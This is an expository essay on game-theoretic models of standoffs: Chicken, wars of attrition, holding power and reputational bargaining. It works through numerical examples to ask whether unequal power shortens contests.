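# Does Unequal Power Shorten Brinkmanship? Chicken-Style Contests from Bargaining Models to the AI Race

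## Chicken, brinkmanship and holding power

Many conflicts last until one side gives in. For example, a union and an employer may sit out a strike, two firms may sell below cost until one leaves the market, or two governments may keep their forces on alert while each expects the other to back down. During the standoff, both sides lose something or risk losing a great deal, but neither wants to give way first. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, models such standoffs with a game called Chicken and with versions of it that play out over time.

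In some models, a standoff between unequal sides lasts longer than one between equals. The common view is that lopsided contests end quickly and even ones drag on, but this requires more assumptions than it first seems to.

### The payoff table

Chicken is named after a dare in which two drivers head straight at each other and the first to swerve loses face. Each driver decides once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to yield or hold firm. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, but any payoffs ranked in the same order would also make the game Chicken.

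| | B yields | B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A holds firm** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If A expects B to hold firm, A yields, because losing 1 is better than losing 10. If A expects B to yield, A holds firm and gains 1. B reasons the same way. The game therefore has two one-sided equilibria, outcomes in which neither driver would gain by switching alone. In one, A holds firm and B yields, and in the other the roles are reversed. The table gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

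In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. Suppose B holds firm with probability *p*. A then expects −10*p* + (1 − *p*) from holding firm and −*p* from yielding, and the two are equal when *p* is 1/10. Each driver holds firm one time in ten, and they crash one time in a hundred. If the payoff from a crash is −*D* instead of −10, each driver holds firm with probability 1/*D*.

This mixed equilibrium has an odd result when the drivers have different amounts to lose. Suppose A loses 5 in a crash and B loses 20. Each driver's probability of holding firm has to leave the *other* driver indifferent, so A holds firm with probability 1/20 and B with probability 1/5. The driver with four times as much to lose holds firm four times as often, and the chance of a crash is still one in a hundred. Anyone who expects the driver with less to lose to win is assuming one of the one-sided equilibria,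 and needs a reason for it from outside the payoff table.

Chicken, also called Hawk-Dove, applies to more than dares. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) derive it from bargaining in which each side can try to commit itself to a claim it cannot withdraw, for instance by moving soldiers onto disputed land. A side gains by committing if the other has not, but two incompatible commitments mean war. They borrow an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two people haggle by post. Each may sign a final offer before the other's letter arrives, and then there is no sale. Their historical example is the Ohio River Valley in the 1750s, where Britain and France sent expeditions and built forts to stake claims. Local commanders clashed, neither government could back down, and the two countries went into a war that neither had wanted.

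### Why the Prisoner's Dilemma is different

If the payoff for mutual firmness in the table is changed from −10 to −½ for each side, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. The worst outcome for either side is then to yield to a rival who holds firm (−1), and holding firm is better whatever the rival does. Both sides therefore hold firm, although both would prefer that both yield. In Baliga and Sjöström's analysis of war, the game is likewise a Prisoner's Dilemma if both players are known to be "dominant strategy hawks", who attack regardless of what the other does. McAdams, in *Beyond the Prisoners' Dilemma*, counts Chicken among the simple coordination games that the more famous Prisoner's Dilemma obscures.

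The prediction that unequal power shortens brinkmanship applies only where mutual firmness is worse for each side than yielding. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, neither side would rather concede than carry on, so inequality cannot speed up a concession. Whether a real rivalry, such as an arms race, meets this condition is an empirical question.

In a hybrid case, A loses 10 if both stand firm, while B loses only ½. B never yields, and if A knows this, A yields at once. Here the inequality does determine the winner, and the contest is as short as possible. This result depends heavily on A knowing that B won't yield.

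### Chicken played over time

The drivers in Chicken choose once, but in a contest over time, such as a strike, a side that held firm yesterday can still concede today. The contest lasts until one side concedes, and the harm both sides suffer in the meantime can take two forms.

In a war of attrition, both sides suffer steady losses. In a strike, for example, workers lose wages and the employer loses sales, and even the winner does not recover what it lost. In brinkmanship, both sides instead share a risk. Each day of a military alert may do little harm, but on any day a collision or a misread radar screen could start a war that both sides want to avoid.

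A certain loss of 4 a month and a 2 per cent monthly chance of losing 200 have the same expected loss in the first month, but their results differ over a year. By then, the side with the certain loss has lost 48. The side that runs the risk has a 78 per cent chance of having lost nothing and a 22 per cent chance of having lost 200, in which case the contest has ended without either side conceding. Financial reserves help a government sustain a steady loss for longer, but they do not make a nuclear war easier to bear. Success in brinkmanship depends instead on resolve, meaning the loss or risk that a side will accept rather than concede.

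Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, shows how close the two forms are in theory. In his model, each bargainer chooses how tough to be, and more toughness always raises the risk that talks break down. In an extension, breakdown only causes a delay. The more risk-averse player gets the smaller share. Real standoffs often mix the two forms. Each week, for example, a naval blockade uses up fuel and wears down crews, and it also risks a collision.

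### Holding power

Holding power, the term for what decides such contests, comes from development economics. Mushtaq Khan (2010) used it in *Political Settlements and the Governance of Growth-Enhancing Institutions* to explain why the same laws work well in one country and badly in another. He argues that powerful groups resist rules that give them less than their power could win. This explanation needed a workable notion of power, which he took from Chicken games. He defined holding power as the capability to engage and survive in conflicts or, in his later wording, "how long a particular organization can hold out".

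Khan divides holding power into the ability to impose costs on others and the ability to absorb the costs that others impose. Money helps with both, up to a point. Richer groups can afford more expensive ways to fight, but poorer groups may be better at bearing pain, and the rich often have commitments that make a long conflict hard for them. Organisation, numbers and a sense of legitimacy also matter, so a larger group does not always have more holding power. Baliga and Sjöström make a related distinction between military capabilities, which determine who would probably win a war, and preferences, which determine how much each side minds fighting one.

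The political scientist Jack Knight had already built a theory of social rules around unequal bargaining. His *Institutions and Social Conflict* (1992) explains institutions as a by-product of struggles over who gets what, in which differences in power produce the solutions. The academic blog Crooked Timber (2024) traces the argument to mixed-motive coordination games, where both sides want an agreement but prefer different terms. According to Kasymov and Zikos's *Understanding Human Actions and Institutional Change* (2017), the theory differs from standard economic accounts in giving the parties unequal "breakdown values", meaning that one can get by without an agreement better than the other.

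Where Khan defines holding power, he measures it in time and uses it to explain who prevails and whether a conflict begins, but he does not predict there how long a conflict will last. In his chapter on a bargaining theory of institutions, Knight says he aims to explain the substantive content of the rules that emerge, which is a matter of who gets what. The claim that unequal contests end sooner is a further inference from the idea of holding power, and it needs its own support.

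Holding power has five components: the cost of waiting, resources, patience, stakes and the fallback position. An invented strike shows how they fit together.

- A strike costs the members 6 a month in lost wages, and casual work brings back 2. The casual work is their fallback position, what they live on without an agreement. The net **cost of waiting** is 4 a month.
- The strike fund, their **resources**, holds 60. At 4 a month it lasts 15 months.
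- Victory is worth 100 to them and the employer's present offer is worth 20, so the **stakes** are 80. Stakes of 80 justify at most 20 months at 4 a month.

The union can hold out for 15 months and would be willing to hold out for 20, so its holding power is 15 months, and a bigger prize would not increase it. If casual earnings rise from 2 to 4, the net cost halves and holding power doubles to 30 months. Holding power also depends on the members' patience, measured by the monthly rate *r* at which they discount the future. With stakes *S* and a monthly cost *k*, they would be willing to hold out for at most ln(1 + *rS*/*k*)/*r* months. If *r* is 5 per cent and casual earnings are still 2, this is about 14 months instead of 20, which is less than the 15 months their fund would last, so their willingness now limits their holding power.

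The limit set by the stakes is calculated at the outset. Money already spent can't be recovered, so a union that expects the employer to give in next week has good reason to keep striking, however much the strike has cost so far.

"Fallback position" can mean either a side's income during the dispute or the terms it gets if it concedes. A better income lets a side hold out longer, while better terms for conceding shorten its holding power because they reduce the stakes. Kasymov and Zikos give an example of the first kind from Kyrgyzstan, where livestock owners bargain each year with herders over price and pasture. An owner who reaches no agreement has to tend the animals himself, and the worse that would be for him, the weaker his bargaining position. The economist Bowles points out that bargainers also have an incentive to divert resources from production into improving their own fallback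 position or damaging their opponent's.

### The prediction, stated exactly

The prediction is that in a Chicken contest over time, the expected time to the first concession falls as the gap in holding power between the rivals widens. Testing this requires comparing pairs of rivals with the same combined holding power and the same knowledge of each other, who differ only in how unequally that power is divided.

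Fixing the combined total matters because a gap can widen when the weaker side gets weaker or when the stronger side gets stronger. If each side holds out until it is exhausted, only the first change shortens the contest. Two rivals who can each last 15 months will fight for 15 months, while rivals who can last 5 and 25 months, the same total, will fight for 5. But if one side can last 15 months and the other's endurance grows from 15 to 60, the contest still takes 15 months.

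But a side that can foresee being outlasted has no reason to endure the months in between, so it may concede on the first day. Any visible gap in holding power is then enough, and a large gap ends the contest no sooner than a small one. Delay seems to shrink gradually as inequality grows only if there is some doubt about who would outlast whom. There may be no delay at all when bargainers know everything and can propose any division. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's bargaining model, as Kasymov and Zikos describe it, players accept the first offer however much power each has.

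A side's concession rate is its chance per month of giving way if it has not done so yet. In these terms, the same condition is that inequality shortens the contest only if it raises the weaker side's rate by more than it lowers the stronger side's. For simplicity, the rates here are constant. If each side concedes at a rate of 5 per cent a month, the expected wait is 1/(0.05 + 0.05), or 10 months. With rates of 1 and 9 per cent, the wait is still 10 months. With rates of 1 and 15 per cent, it falls to just over 6.

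### Onset, victory and damage

Whether a conflict starts is a separate question from how long it lasts. Khan argues that if observable traits such as wealth determined which group had more holding power, most conflicts might never begin, because the weaker group would give way in advance. He says conflicts happen largely because determination and skill at mobilising people are hard to see. If he is right, records of conflicts leave out many of the most unequal pairs.

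Formal models give less support to the idea that inequality keeps the peace. Powell (1996), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, adds to Rubinstein's model the option of imposing a settlement by force. Each side knows what it would lose by using force, but not what the other would lose. A weaker bargainer is more likely to accept any given offer, but its opponent also demands more, which makes refusal more likely. On balance, war is least likely when the division of territory expected from fighting is close to the existing one, whether or not the two sides are equally strong. When the side content with the bargaining terms moves first, the other either accepts its opening offer or resorts to force, so the distribution of power affects the chance of a breakdown but not the length of the bargaining, which ends without delay.

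Powell's second effect also casts doubt on the prediction about duration. The Chicken table holds the prize fixed, but if a stronger side can demand more, the weaker side stands to lose more and has a reason to hold out longer.

Raising the cost of conflict can make conflict more or less likely, depending on how high the cost already is. In the model from *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2017), an increase from a low level makes each side readier to concede, which makes a challenge more tempting and conflict more likely. Further increases discourage challenges only when the cost is already very large.

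In *Changing Social Norms*, Ensminger and Knight conclude from their study of the Orma, a pastoral people in Kenya, that asymmetries in bargaining power are the most important source of changes in norms. This is evidence that power affects who wins, but not that it affects how long the bargaining lasts.

When both sides suffer steady losses, damage grows with time, and Bowles notes that a war of attrition can use up the entire value of the prize. When the sides instead share a risk of disaster, a shorter contest can be more dangerous. If their concession rates add up to 10 per cent a month and the monthly risk of disaster is 2 per cent, the contest lasts about 8 months on average and has about a 17 per cent chance of ending in disaster. If greater inequality raises the combined concession rate to 16 per cent, but the stronger side, sure of its position, pushes the monthly risk up to 6 per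 cent, the average contest shortens to about four and a half months and the chance that it ends in disaster rises to 27 per cent.

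## When each side knows how long the other can last

The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the war of attrition in 1974 to study contests between animals, and economists soon applied it to price wars and bargaining. In the simplest version, two sides fight over a prize. Each side values the prize at *v* and pays *c* per unit of time to fight, and both numbers may differ between the sides. Each side knows the other's numbers as well as its own. When one side concedes, the other gets the prize and both stop paying. Neither can run out of money, so a side's holding power is *v*/*c*.

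### Leaving at once

Suppose B's holding power is one year and B expects A to fight for two. B would lose twice what the prize is worth by outlasting A, and any shorter fight would bring losses without winning the prize. B does best to concede at once. A then wins without fighting, so A has no reason to change its plan either. This is an equilibrium in which the contest ends immediately.

A does not have to be the stronger side. B would concede just as quickly to a rival with a holding power of six months if B expected that rival to fight for two years. A's threat to keep fighting is credible if the contest has no final date, because A's position is then the same every day. As long as A expects B to give up in the next moment, A gains more than it loses by waiting one more moment. *Evolving Wars of Attrition* (Gieczewski 2023) notes that the classic model therefore does not determine who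 should win or how long the loser will take to concede.

### Conceding at random

In other equilibria, both sides choose their moment at random. Suppose B concedes at a rate λ<sub>B</sub>. If A fights on for a short time *dt*, it pays *c*<sub>A</sub>*dt* and has a chance λ<sub>B</sub>*dt* of winning *v*<sub>A</sub>. If the expected gain were larger than the cost, A would never leave, and if it were smaller, A would leave now. A is willing to leave at random only if the two are equal:

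λ<sub>B</sub> = *c*<sub>A</sub>/*v*<sub>A</sub>, and by the same argument λ<sub>A</sub> = *c*<sub>B</sub>/*v*<sub>B</sub>.

The lecture notes *Nonlinear War of Attrition with Complete Information* explain why the chance of conceding has to be spread smoothly over time. If B were certain to stay through March, A would not endure the month only to leave at the end of it. If B were likely to leave at noon on 1 April, A would never leave just before then.

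The expected duration is again 1 divided by the sum of the two rates:

*T* = 1/(*c*<sub>A</sub>/*v*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>/*v*<sub>B</sub>).

Each side concedes at a rate set by its *rival's* costs and prize, so the stronger side concedes faster. The same logic applies in one-shot Chicken, where the driver with more to lose holds firm more often. The table gives examples, in years.

| A's holding power | B's holding power | A's concession rate | B's concession rate | Expected duration | A's chance of winning |
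|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 50% |

In the first row, the prize is worth one year of costs to each side (*c*/*v* is 1 for both), and the contest lasts six months on average. In the second, A is four times as strong, with a *c*/*v* of 0.25. A concedes at the same rate as before, but B concedes at a quarter of its old rate, because a smaller chance of victory is enough to keep A fighting. The contest now lasts almost ten months on average, and B, the weaker side, wins four times out of five.

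So inequality lengthens the contest when it comes from strengthening one side, and shortens it when it comes from weakening one side, as in the third row. The prediction stated earlier compares pairs with the same combined holding power, such as those in the second and fourth rows. Both pairs have a total of five years, and the unequal pair finishes sooner, in 0.8 years instead of 1.25. An unequal pair always finishes sooner than an equal pair with the same total, because *T* is the product of the two holding powers divided by their sum, and for a given sum the product is largest when they are equal. On this comparison the random equilibrium agrees with the prediction, but perversely, because inequality makes the *stronger* side concede sooner, while the weaker side holds out longer than it would against an equal.

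If both sides value the prize equally, a shorter contest does not reduce the total damage, because their expected costs add up to exactly the value of the prize, however unequal their yearly costs are. In the second row, for a prize worth 1, the two sides together incur costs of 1.25 a year for 0.8 years, which comes to 1. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) report a similar result from Maynard Smith's original game between equals, where the average cost of the time spent matches the value of the prize.

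Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, found all the equilibria, including a range between these two kinds. One side, but not both, may concede at the very start with some probability *p*. If it doesn't, both sides then concede at the usual rates. The expected duration is therefore (1 − *p*)*T*, anywhere from zero to *T*. If B in the second row concedes at the start with probability 37.5 per cent, the expected duration falls from 0.8 to 0.5 years, the same as for the equal pair in the first row, and each side wins half the time. Costs and prizes do not determine *p*, so they do not determine whether strengthening A lengthens the contest.

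### The case for the weaker side leaving first

Few theorists like the random equilibrium when the sides are unequal. Gieczewski calls its prediction about the winner implausible, and Agastya and McAfee (2006), in *Continuing Wars of Attrition*, call it a defect. They add that an early concession by the weaker side does not fix it. In the example, the stronger side still loses four out of five contests that last beyond the first moment, which are the ones an observer would see.

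Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson (1989), in *Reputation and Patience in the "War of Attrition"*, proposed a way to choose among the equilibria. They supposed that each player might follow a fixed "irrational" strategy instead of calculating, and studied what happens as this becomes very unlikely. Depending on the irrational strategies, only one equilibrium may survive, in which the weaker player (for example, the more impatient one) concedes immediately. Gieczewski notes that in later models of this family, the stronger side wins at once if the two players' chances of being irrational shrink to zero at similar speeds. Myatt (2005) found a similar instant exit among rivals who do not know each other's valuations.

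If this is the right equilibrium, inequality does shorten contests, but in the single jump described earlier, where any visible gap is enough.

A known end to the contest can have the same effect even when every player is rational. Late in the contest, a side may have so little left to endure that it would rather wait for the end than concede. Random concession survives only if both sides reach that point at exactly the same moment. Hendricks and colleagues consider this likely only when the game is symmetric, so they expect equilibria with random concession mainly where the sides are alike or the contest has no fixed end.

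### A shrinking market

*The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information* (Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon, 2019) cites a 1985 model by Pankaj Ghemawat and Barry Nalebuff as a case with a single equilibrium, which involves no randomness. In the model, two unequal firms share a declining market, and each decides when to exit. Demand is certain to fall eventually to a level at which neither firm would stay, whatever the other did, and both firms can reason backwards from that level.

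Reasoning backwards can favour the smaller firm. Suppose two firms each own one plant that must run at or near full capacity, and the large plant needs a bigger market to cover its costs. From year 6, demand will be too low to support both plants, and both will lose money while both stay open. On its own, the large plant could cover its costs until year 7 and the small one until year 10. The large firm will therefore close by year 7 even if its rival leaves first. If the small firm loses 1 by waiting from year 6 to year 7 and earns 3 over the following three years, it will wait. The large firm can predict this and has nothing to gain from a year of losses, so it closes in year 6.

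There is no fight, because both firms know that the smaller one can hold out longer. Someone who measured strength by size would also predict no fight, but would expect the larger firm to win.

The order of exit becomes less certain if demand fluctuates as it declines. *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty* (Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti, 2022) describes a 2004 model by Pauli Murto that adds such fluctuations to Ghemawat and Nalebuff's model. In Murto's model, the firm with less to gain from selling its assets has more reason to stay but may still leave first.

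### Do fluctuations rule out a fight?

Georgiadis and colleagues argue that fluctuations in market conditions remove the random equilibrium when the firms are unequal. In their model, two firms earn the same profit while both are in the market, and this profit rises and falls with market conditions. The firms differ only in exit value, which is what each gets if it leaves. Each firm decides whether to leave based on current conditions, not on how long the contest has lasted.

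In an invented example, a market price represents the conditions. Each firm has a threshold, the price at which it would leave if it expected its rival to stay forever. Firm 1 has a low exit value and a threshold of 40. Firm 2 could sell its business for more, so it has a threshold of 50 and less holding power.

At prices between 40 and 50, firm 1 has no reason to leave, whatever firm 2 does. Both firms could concede at random only over the same range of prices, because a firm in that position keeps paying only if its rival might leave. But firm 2's range would have to start at 50 and firm 1's at 40, so they cannot both concede at random. This is true however small the difference between the firms and however mild the price fluctuations.

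Only equilibria without randomness remain. In one, firm 2, the weaker firm, leaves when the price first reaches 50. If the firms' exit values are close enough, there is also an equilibrium in which firm 2 stays and firm 1 leaves at 40. If the gap is large, only the first is possible. The firms don't both hold on below their own thresholds in either equilibrium, so neither involves the mutual waste of a war of attrition. Georgiadis and colleagues conclude that a model in which the rivals know everything may be unsuitable for studying wasteful fights.

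Décamps and colleagues argue that unequal rivals can still fight, and they build an equilibrium for the same kind of duopoly in which both firms stay in below their thresholds. In the example, firm 1 leaves with some probability when the price is at 40, and firm 2 leaves for certain if the price falls to, say, 33. Firm 2 stays in below 50 because the price may reach 40 and firm 1 may then leave. At 40, firm 1 can take its exit value or stay in the hope that the price will drop to 33 and drive firm 2 out. The lower price must make firm 1 indifferent between these two options.

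The papers disagree because they allow the firms different strategies. Georgiadis and colleagues let a firm leave for certain at some prices, or leave at a given rate per unit of time over a range of prices. Décamps and colleagues also let it concentrate its chance of leaving on a single price, such as 40. A price on this kind of random path, once it touches 40, touches it again infinitely often in the next instant, so a fixed chance of leaving at each touch would amount to leaving for certain. Décamps and colleagues instead tie the chance to "local time", a measure of how much time the price has spent around 40. They defend this strategy as the limit of a simpler one. If the price moved in small steps, a firm could leave with a modest probability whenever the price was at 40, and their strategy is what this becomes as the steps shrink.

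That defence seems sound, and it shows that inequality and fluctuation do not by themselves rule out fighting, though not that unequal firms will fight. Décamps and colleagues concede that they have added equilibria to a model that already had too many, but they offer a way to detect theirs. While both firms hold out, their market values should move in opposite directions, since each firm gains when its rival comes closer to leaving. In a 2024 revision, *The War of Attrition under Uncertainty*, they attribute the delay to the weaker firm's hope that conditions might turn in its favour.

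### When one side's loss is the other's gain

In the models above, conditions get better or worse for both firms together, as when a whole market grows or shrinks. Gieczewski considers conditions that favour one side as much as they hurt the other, as when customers move between two firms or public opinion shifts between a government and protesters. Conditions can become so favourable to one side that it would want to keep fighting whatever its rival did. He also assumes that conditions don't tend to drift back towards the middle.

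These assumptions leave essentially one equilibrium, in which neither side chooses at random. Each side surrenders when conditions become bad enough for it. Both fight on in the "disputed region" between the two surrender points because conditions may turn their way, and either may win.

In one of Gieczewski's numerical examples, the prize is worth 2 to each side, and each unit of time spent fighting reduces A's payoff by 5 + θ and B's by 5 − θ. Here θ measures how far conditions favour B, and it changes at random with no trend. By his formulas, A surrenders when θ rises to about 0.31, and B surrenders when it falls to about −0.31. Raising the prize's value to A from 2 to 2.2 moves these thresholds to about 0.56 and −0.08. If the contest starts at θ = 0, this change raises A's chance of winning from 50 to 88 per cent and cuts the expected duration by more than half. Once the prize is worth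 about 2.27 to A, B gives up immediately.

Here a growing gap gradually shortens the contest to nothing, although A has become stronger and B no weaker. In the random equilibrium of the classic model, the same kind of change lengthened the contest. But the result depends on the starting value of θ. At 0.25, A is already close to surrender, and raising its prize from 2 to 2.2 makes the expected contest almost three times as long, because the larger prize offsets A's bad position and brings the two sides close to an even match. A measure of power asymmetry that counts only stakes or only circumstances can therefore increase even as the two sides become more evenly matched.

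Gieczewski's model comes close to the classic one as conditions change more slowly. The disputed region then shrinks towards a point, and a side with a higher ratio of cost to prize than its rival concedes at once. Equal rivals still fight, but on average they waste half the value of the prize, compared with all of it in the random equilibrium.

Gieczewski's model and that of Georgiadis and colleagues give different answers because they let different things vary. He combines them in an extension where both the size of the market and the firms' shares of it change. The extension again has one equilibrium, and either firm may quit first.

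Records of how long contests last could help distinguish these theories. With random concession, an ongoing contest has the same chance of ending every day, so very short contests are the most common. In Gieczewski's model, conditions usually need some time to reach a surrender point, so very short contests are rare and the most common length is somewhat longer.

### Wars made up of many battles

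Agastya and McAfee begin by observing that weak sides often do fight. Their examples include the Vietnamese against France and the United States, and the young software firm Netscape against Microsoft. They think the classic model is wrong to allow only two actions, staying and leaving. In that model, a side with low costs cannot drive its rival out with a show of force, as they think the United States tried to do in the Gulf War of 1991.

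They replace the single contest with a tug-of-war. The front is on a line of positions, with one side's defeat at each end. In every round, both sides choose how much effort to spend, and the front moves one step against the side that spends less. If they spend the same, it stays put. Victory has positive value for the winner and defeat has negative value for the loser, while a war that never ends is worth zero to both. Both sides discount the future, so a defeat ten rounds away is less bad than a defeat now.

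This gives the weaker side a reason to resist even when it expects to lose. Suppose defeat means a loss of 100, and the weaker side discounts future losses by 10 per cent a round. If it is five steps from defeat and makes no further effort, it loses the 100 five rounds later, which is equivalent to losing 59 today. Winning the next battle would put it six steps from defeat instead of four, which is worth about 11 today. When it is one step from defeat, winning a battle is worth about 17. The weaker side therefore fights hardest when it is closest to losing, and the stronger side has to match it. If the sides were perfectly patient, this motive would disappear because delaying defeat would have no value.

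The side with more to gain from a battle wins it more than half the time, and its chances improve as it approaches victory. How long the war lasts depends largely on how often that side wins. A side that wins 60 per cent of battles gains, on balance, one step every five battles and needs about 50 to advance ten steps. A side that wins 90 per cent needs 12 or 13. Unequal odds in battle shorten the war but don't end it on the first day, as they would if the weaker side could only stay or leave.

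In this model, unlike in the random equilibrium, lowering a side's cost of effort always improves its prospects. When there are very many small battles, it also shortens the war if that side was already likely to win, and lengthens it if that side was likely to lose. Similarly, in Gieczewski's example, a larger prize for one side shortened the contest if that side started level and prolonged it if that side was close to surrender.

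Some of these wars have no winner. If the players are impatient enough, there can be a stretch in the middle of the line where neither side finds any effort worthwhile, so the front stays there. A losing side may make a last effort to push the front back into this stretch and turn a probable defeat into a draw.

Agastya and McAfee apply the model to colonial wars, in which the local side fights for its existence while the foreign power would survive defeat. As what the local side would lose in defeat grows without limit, the positions from which the foreign power can win disappear, and it loses unless it wins instantly. But the foreign power can usually fight at lower cost, so the likely winner depends on how far this advantage makes up for the local side's greater stake.

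## When each side must guess how long the other can last

A union knows the size of its own strike fund but can only guess how much the employer loses each day the factory is idle. The employer has the reverse problem. In most of the models discussed so far, each side knows both figures. When each knows only its own, the weaker side may sensibly hold out because it doesn't yet know it is weaker.

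Waiting is a more convincing sign of staying power than talking. A weak side gains as much as a strong one from claiming that it can last for years, so its rival has no reason to believe the claim. But a side that values the prize little, or loses a lot each day, soon finds that another day of waiting is not worth the loss.

### Learning by waiting

Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, work through a simple case. Each side's holding power, again the value of the prize divided by the yearly cost of fighting, is equally likely to be anything between zero and one year. Each side knows its own holding power but not its rival's. If both follow the same rule, a side with holding power *v* gives up after

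−*v* − ln(1 − *v*) years.

A side with a holding power of six months gives up after ten weeks, and one with a holding power of 0.9 years lasts almost 17 months. A side with holding power *y* must again be indifferent between leaving and staying when it gives up, so its rival must be conceding at a rate of 1/*y* at that moment. A stronger side faces the same rate but has more to win relative to its costs, so it stays. Since past losses do not affect its decision, it may even spend more than the prize is worth.

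Under this rule, the side with more holding power always wins, and the average contest lasts two months. If the sides differ only in how much they value the prize, together they spend half of what the prize is worth to the average winner, compared with its full value in Maynard Smith's original game.

But the rule is only one of infinitely many equilibria. Suppose both sides expect B to be the aggressive one. There is then an equilibrium in which an A with a holding power of 0.9 years leaves at the same moment as a B with only 0.5. More generally, A and B leave together when

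*y*<sub>A</sub>/(1 − *y*<sub>A</sub>) = *K* × *y*<sub>B</sub>/(1 − *y*<sub>B</sub>),

and *K* can be any positive number. Here it is 9, and in the symmetric rule it is 1. With *K* at 9, B wins 82 per cent of contests, although A is just as likely to be strong. The average contest also shortens, from about nine weeks to five and a half.

Only the sides' expectations of each other have changed, not their power. Nalebuff and Riley point out that any visible difference, such as age or colour among animals, can determine which side acts aggressively. A record of short, one-sided contests may therefore reflect a settled convention about who gives way rather than unequal holding power.

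### A deadline or a few fanatics

In the most extreme equilibrium, one side plans to fight forever and the other always leaves at once. The first side loses nothing by this plan because it never has to carry it out. Nalebuff and Riley suggest adding a small chance that an animal, once in a fight, becomes enraged and never gives in. Planning to fight forever then risks unlimited losses, and only one equilibrium remains, which is the symmetric one if the two sides' prospects are identical.

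Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, asks which equilibrium remains when the sides' prospects differ. His first version, *Instant Exit from the War of Attrition* (1999), relied on a small chance of "craziness", meaning that a player is an obstinate type who never concedes, however much it loses by fighting on. The 2005 paper adds two other devices. One is a deadline: if both sides are still fighting when it arrives, a coin toss awards the prize. The other makes the winner bear part of the loss it would have suffered in the extra time it had planned to fight. All three devices penalize extreme threats and lead to the same result.

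If the contest has a deadline, we can work backwards from it. A side that lasts until the deadline has an even chance of the prize, so it will stay to the end if half its holding power exceeds the time left. Because this rule is the same for both sides, the weakest A that could still be fighting when the final stretch begins has the same holding power as the weakest B.

Before that point, each side must be leaving at a rate that keeps its rival willing to wait. Suppose A's possible levels of holding power are spread thinly over a wide range, while B's are bunched together. Each side quits once a rising cutoff passes its holding power. A's cutoff must rise quickly to produce a given chance that A leaves, while a small rise is enough for B. The two cutoffs must meet when the final stretch begins, so B's must have been well above A's earlier. B therefore leaves early unless it is exceptionally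 strong, while A stays even if it is fairly weak. This early gap is wider when the deadline is later, and if the deadline is far enough away, B almost always leaves almost immediately.

In one of Myatt's examples, A's holding power averages 12 months and B's averages 8, both with exponential distributions, so higher levels are progressively rarer. The deadline is ten years away. A B of median strength has a holding power of five and a half months. It is stronger than A 37 per cent of the time but wins only 15 per cent of the time. By his formulas, it leaves after about two and a half weeks, whereas an A with the same holding power would stay for three months. Across all possible pairs, B is the stronger side in 40 per cent of contests, but it loses nearly all of them as the deadline is moved further away.

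### Strength in the eyes of the rival

This result depends on perceived strength, meaning what the rival believes about a side's holding power before the contest begins. Myatt ranks these beliefs by their upper tails. If both sides are assumed to have holding power of at least some high figure, the stronger side is the one less likely to be only just above it, whatever the beliefs imply about ordinary levels. Only very strong sides would carry out a threat to fight for a very long time, so the threat is more credible from a side that is more likely to be very strong.

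This makes uncertainty about a player's strength an advantage to that player. Suppose beliefs about both sides follow normal distributions. A's holding power averages 1 year with a standard deviation of 1, and B's averages 1.5 years with a standard deviation of 0.5. B usually has more holding power, but A is 17 times as likely as B to have a holding power above 3 years and more than 4,000 times as likely to have one above 4. A therefore has the greater perceived strength, and B leaves. Myatt (2025), in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, confirms that a player about whom others are less certain tends to have greater perceived strength.

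*One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining* models a negotiation in which player A does not know which of two discount rates player B uses, so she can't tell how patient he is. If either player might be an obstinate type who never changes an opening demand, the two usually settle almost at once, and A gets about what she would if she knew B was the more patient type.

In these models, a gap in perceived strength shortens contests, as predicted. A gap in actual holding power has no such effect unless the rival can see it. Each side therefore has a reason to look strong, even by using up resources to seem rich. The theory is also hard to test, because which side ranks as stronger depends on the beliefs for which the rivals have the least evidence. Two governments may have a reasonable sense of each other's ordinary limits but no idea which of them is more likely to be fanatical.

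Myatt expects the weaker side to exit rapidly, but not always instantly, if the deadline or the share of obstinate players is realistic. In his exponential example, even a deadline 10,000 years away leaves the median B about a 3 per cent chance of winning. Real fighting also still occurs if both sides' holding power has the same known maximum, though he regards an exact match as a special case.

Myatt applies the idea to government debt. Economists had modelled delays in balancing a budget as a war of attrition between social groups, each hoping that the other would accept higher taxes, and had assumed that the groups looked equally strong. In Britain after the First World War, the Conservatives were dominant and stabilisation came quickly, on terms that suited their supporters. Myatt attributes this to their greater perceived strength. His explanation fits this one case, but so would most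 theories in which power matters.

If exit is this fast, long contests need another explanation. Myatt suggests that fighting may produce evidence about who is stronger. A side that looks weaker would then have a reason to stay for the first rounds, in case the evidence changes its rival's mind about which of them is stronger.

### Bargaining with a rival who may never budge

In *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000), two sides divide a pie of size 1, and each begins by demanding a share. They know each other's costs and are unsure only whether the other is obstinate. An obstinate side always demands the same share and never accepts less. A flexible side would accept less but can pretend to be obstinate.

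Neither side will suggest a compromise halfway through, because doing so reveals that it is flexible while its rival may still be obstinate. The rival then gains by continuing to appear obstinate, so the flexible side does best to accept its demand at once. Levin (2006), in the lecture notes *Bargaining and Reputation*, compares revealing flexibility to admitting defeat. Bargaining therefore becomes a war of attrition. Abreu and Gul show that this happens whatever the order of offers, as long as both sides can make them often. The result depends on how rigid the obstinate types are. If some of them would accept 80 per cent of what they demand, an offer of that size could be worth making, and the order of offers might matter again.

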